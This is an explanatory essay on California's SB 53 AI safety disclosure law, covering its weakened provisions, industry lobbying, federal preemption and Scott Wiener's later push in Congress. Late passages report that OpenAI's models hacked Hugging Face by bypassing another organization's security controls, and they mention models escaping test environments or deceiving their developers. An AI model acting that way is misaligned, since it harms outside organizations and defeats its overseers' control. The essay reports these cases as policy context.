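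Senator Jerry McNerney said in a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that SB 813 "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel. The release describes the framework as voluntary. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed August amendments clarifying that developers need not hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to build or operate an AI system.

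An early version of SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification. If a model certified by a state-approved body later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that the final law contains neither the presumption nor the commission.

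The 2026 laws don't replace the audit requirement dropped from SB 53. They may produce a supply of qualified auditors, but they don't require any developer to use one. They could make a future audit requirement easier to pass, since the registry is due a year before SB 53's audits would have begun. The November 2026 Carnegie report, whose writers include Ziosi and Cuéllar, still lists a stronger evaluation system among the things California needs.

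### The revenue threshold

The other clear departure from the group's recommendations is that most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The group had called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". It argued that small companies can build influential and possibly dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It also argued that such thresholds can cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

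The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this passage against the bill, arguing that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk, regardless of who built it. Their objection was reasonable, and the September amendments made the problem worse by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, defended the exemption, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The working group's report also offers some support for this view, in a passage the trade groups did not quote. The group wrote that an exemption based on revenue or number of employees may be appropriate if lawmakers want to encourage startups.

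SB 53 also avoids half of the group's objection by combining a revenue threshold with one for computing power. A large retailer that experiments with AI won't be covered unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. But the exemption for small frontier developers is hard to justify by cost, because a company that can afford a training run of that size can probably afford to write a safety document. The exemption is easier to defend politically, since fears for startups had done much to damage SB 1047.

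Removing the revenue threshold would not have solved the DeepSeek problem by itself, because a small company's model might also fall below 10^26 operations. The group advised against relying on computing power alone, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. It thought computing power might serve as an easy first screen, followed by closer scrutiny. SB 53 follows that screen with a revenue test, which indicates what a company can afford but does not measure how dangerous its model is.

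### Whether SB 53 answers the veto message

SB 53 keeps the computing threshold from SB 1047 and adds one based on revenue, so it is at least as open as SB 1047 was to Newsom's criticism that such a law could miss small but dangerous models. Its requirements also don't depend on whether a company deploys its model in a high-risk setting, another of his complaints about SB 1047, though this matters less because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure.

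SB 53 does better than SB 1047 on evidence because the legislature had the working group's expert report to work from, and because the law should produce more information about risks.

Newsom had also asked for rules that could keep pace with the technology, and the working group wanted officials to be able to change both the numbers in a threshold and what it measures. SB 53 only partly provides for this. The California Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and may propose criteria based on what models can do, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was also more adaptable in this respect than the final SB 53, because it would have let a state agency update its computing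 threshold without a new law.

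## Why the industry fought SB 53 less

The technology industry still objected to SB 53, but much less loudly than it had to SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z all lobbied against the 2024 bill, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it after Newsom signed it. Opposition may have softened because SB 53 asked for less, large developers already did much of what it required, and some companies had begun to hope for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws.

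### Who stood where in September 2025

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's supporters and opponents on 11 September 2025, two days before the final vote. Its list had more than 50 supporters, including unions, children's advocates, AI safety groups and a few small AI companies. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them.

Anthropic had announced its endorsement three days earlier, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to back the bill. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other developers already did, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. It also wanted developers held to the same rules, because competition might otherwise tempt them to cut back on safety and disclosure as their models grew more powerful. It preferred disclosure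 to the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued SB 1047.

Every opponent on the committee's lists was an association. Five opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments. Individual companies may still have had objections, since an association can object on behalf of members who would rather not be named.

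The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter that was polite compared with the opposition in 2024. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" before repeating their complaints about fines, deadlines and trade secrets. They also wanted an explicit provision that a developer's duties do not extend to a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified.

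On whistleblowers, the three groups argued that existing law already protected AI workers and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They cited a state law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither is a good substitute, because a model that could help someone build a weapon isn't obviously an unsafe working condition, and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies.

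OpenAI's position is less clear. On 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or ask for a veto.

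That would have been a large concession because, as Lehane worded it, a company could satisfy California by signing, whether or not it then kept its promises. He argued that national bodies, unlike a state, can run tests that need sensitive information and security expertise. That is probably true, but SB 53 does not require California to run any tests.

Press accounts of OpenAI's stance differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* relays a Politico report that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against the bill. Both can be right, because a company can lobby against a bill without publicly opposing it.

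After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). A company gives up nothing by praising a law that has already passed, so these statements are weaker evidence than Anthropic's endorsement before the vote.

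The venture capital firm a16z hardly softened its opposition. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, warned that SB 53 could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told Nolan that such fears were "overblown" because the law applies only to companies whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

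### A bill that asked for less

SB 53 had dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing dangerous models and its duty of reasonable care before the September amendments narrowed it further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that those amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were:

| Provision | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
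|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| Certain categories of safety incident | Could include events without harm | Only events that cause harm |
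| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Allowed if reasonable and made in good faith |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Not restricted | Overridden by the state |

Smaller changes excluded general-purpose models below the computing threshold, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share value, which no longer count as property damage. The last exclusion is sensible because a stock market reaction to bad news about a model might otherwise have counted toward the $1 billion that defines a catastrophe.

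Other changes, such as the lower penalty and the exclusion of contractors, removed real protections. The good-faith exemption is easier to defend because developers have to make uncertain judgments about risk, and a strict rule might lead them to publish as little as possible.

Critics thought Wiener had given away too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that lawmakers had traded away its safety and liability provisions. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 "a step forward", according to Nolan, but wanted stronger minimum standards and technically robust third-party evaluation. He also thought the penalties were weak, even compared with those in the European Union's AI Act.

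The reply to these critics is that a narrower bill could become law. Wiener has said he worked with Newsom on a bill the governor would sign. This is a good defense of the move away from SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed. It is a weaker defense of each September amendment, because the committee attributed those to opponents' concerns and did not say the governor had demanded them. Newsom might have signed a bill with a $10 million penalty or protection for contractors.

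The 5 September amendments also don't seem to have changed many positions. Six days later, the main trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener changed it again. Anthropic endorsed it three days after the amendments, but in its letter it praised the move from mandates to disclosure and did not mention the lower penalty. The best evidence that a lighter bill reduced opposition is therefore the contrast with SB 1047, which Anthropic never fully endorsed, even after Wiener accepted several of its suggestions.

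Exempting small companies probably helped too, by splitting the opposition. In 2024, investors, founders and large companies had united around the fear that SB 1047 would crush startups. In 2025, the Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 53 exempted small developers of risky models, while a16z complained that it would burden startups, so a lawmaker who tried to satisfy one would have annoyed the other.

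### Promises companies had already made

A statement from OpenAI, which did not endorse SB 53, supports Anthropic's claim that the bill formalized existing practice. In August 2025, OpenAI's Lehane told Newsom that the company intended to sign the European code and that the code already created "requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". A company that had to write documents for the European code would need little extra work to publish them in California.

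Existing practice can't be the whole explanation, because companies had also made safety promises before they fought SB 1047. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the heads of the major AI labs had gone to Congress, the White House and Seoul to promise safety testing. He said they objected when he tried to write that promise into law: "now they all hate that".

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 would not have courts judge whether companies' safety practices were good enough, which gave companies reason to accept a law based on those practices. The bill's use of existing practices and its narrower role for courts are therefore overlapping causes of the weaker opposition.

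Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the law, because a company that already pays for safety work gains when its competitors have to do the same. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, and said the law ensured that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Under the law, though, a large developer may still weaken its framework in public.

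### The turn to federal preemption

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they preferred national rules. Anthropic (2025) still supported a state law in the meantime because, as it wrote in its endorsement, advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI (2025), in a post accompanying its letter to Newsom, warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. It wanted California to align with national and international standards.

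The final text of SB 53 partly met OpenAI's request. It allows OES to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of some of the state's rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. Voluntary agreements with federal agencies do not qualify, and neither does the European code. OpenAI may have been referring to this clause when it praised the path to harmonization.

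On 18 September 2025, five days after SB 53 passed, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the choice between a nationwide strategy and "Californication", according to the title page of the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026).

Even so, preemption is the least convincing of the three causes. Earlier in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against Senator Ted Cruz's proposal to stop states from regulating AI, so a company that ignored SB 53 because it expected Congress to override it would have taken a considerable risk. Companies could also lobby in both Washington and Sacramento. McCune attacked SB 53 and the prospect of "50 compliance regimes" in the same statement. Hopes for a federal law may have made a mild state law easier to tolerate, but companies' statements from 2025 don't show that they fought less for this reason.

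Wiener's view of federal power is more moderate than his opponents sometimes suggest. He told Frazier and colleagues that ideally a functional federal government would regulate AI, rather than 50 states with different rules, but said he was "not holding my breath". California passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality (which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic) in 2018, and seven years later Congress had not passed a law on either. He repeated the point to Mission Local (2026) while running for Congress.

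Wiener is most worried about a "watered-down" federal law that also stops states from passing better ones. He has seen something similar before, when the Federal Communications Commission under Ajit Pai abolished federal net neutrality rules and tried to ban state rules too. A court overturned the ban. Wiener called President Trump's executive order against state AI laws "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

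Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Wiener for Lawfare, made a better case for federal control than the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. He argued that the way a company builds a frontier model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California, and that California can regulate it only because the companies happen to be there. He agreed with Wiener that California was legally free to act, because Congress had not preempted state law, and he accepted that states should regulate local matters such as data centers' electricity use or AI in renting and hiring. Wiener agreed that federal action would be ideal, but said that California dominates technology and so should also lead on safety. He thought states should work together to keep their rules consistent.

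California's dominance gives it influence over the companies, but doesn't explain why it should make decisions that affect Minnesotans just as much. The two men mostly agree that Congress should decide, but they differ over what a state should do while Congress does nothing. Wiener's examples suggest that California might have had to wait a very long time for Congress to act.

This position is in some tension with SB 53, which overrides city and county rules on frontier models. But Wiener objects when a higher government removes a lower government's rules and puts little or nothing in their place, and SB 53 at least sets statewide rules.

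### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

By July 2026 OpenAI was treating state laws as a route to the national standard it wanted. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published six days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack, the company praised safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane called the process "reverse federalism", where states agree on safeguards while the federal government builds toward a common rule.

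OpenAI went further on 21 August, when it asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin reports that it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as behavior that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

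That definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack but may be too narrow. It would apparently exclude a model that escaped its test environment without threatening another organization's data, or one that deceived its own developer. The September 2025 amendments had removed independent audits and lowered penalties, and neither Constantin nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI asked for audits or higher penalties.

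Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had needed substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It had also argued in 2025 that small companies could not afford the compliance costs that large ones could.

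The argument that the new rules would protect OpenAI from competition depends on whom they would cover. If they applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53 does, small developers would be exempt and OpenAI's main competitors could afford to comply. Kimura's concern would be much stronger if California extended the rules to everyone. He accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

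OpenAI had good reasons to ask for regulation, whether or not it wanted to hinder competitors. Its models had just hacked another company, and supporting regulation was a way to show that it took the problem seriously. It was also already paying for much of the monitoring it proposed, so, like Anthropic in 2025, it was asking the state to require something it had begun to do on its own.

### Wiener's move to Congress

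Wiener has also changed his position. In his campaign platform for Congress, he proposed a federal regulator and national disclosure rules modeled on SB 53, but added that "transparency is not enough" and that developers should have to meet minimum safety standards. He would also let federal officials review whatever companies redact from their public documents, which would fix one of SB 53's weaknesses.

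AI had become a campaign issue in San Francisco by then. *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (Miller, 2026) reports that Wiener and his opponent, Connie Chan, clashed in an October debate over who would regulate AI more aggressively.

After his victory, Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he supports mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a "kill switch" requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He still opposes broad federal preemption. Most of the measures he supports were in SB 1047, which suggests that he left them out of SB 53 because they could not pass, not because he had stopped believing in them. Early in 2026, months before the Hugging Face hack, he had told an audience that audits could return under California's next governor.

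Some of his demands are new and go well beyond SB 1047. Lotz (2026) reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* that on 3 December he called for "very strong action" within the new Congress's first 100 days. He wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, until strong safeguards exist, if it is ever allowed. He also wants to cap the computing power that companies use for research and training. SB 1047 would have let a developer train a model of any size if it took the required precautions.

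Wiener may not be able to do much about this soon. He joins a Democratic majority that seems ready to regulate AI, but a new member of Congress has limited power, as Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*. Wiener is only "cautiously optimistic" because Congress has a poor record on technology and Trump may refuse to sign a strong bill.

His campaign also brought him closer to Anthropic, one of the companies he wants to regulate. Newsroom America reports that the campaign received more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Federal donation limits make it likely that the group spent this money independently rather than giving it to the campaign. His opponents criticized the support anyway. Wiener answered that the group had backed him for his record,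 saying he was the first American lawmaker to get AI regulation passed.

That answer is overstated, since Colorado passed a broad AI law before SB 53. But the order of events supports its main point. Wiener introduced SB 1047 when Anthropic had doubts about it, so the company's money does not explain why he took up the subject. A limit on computing power and a block on self-improving AI would also restrict Anthropic as much as its competitors. The critics are still reasonable to worry about the future, because he will have to vote on rules for a company that helped fund his supporters.
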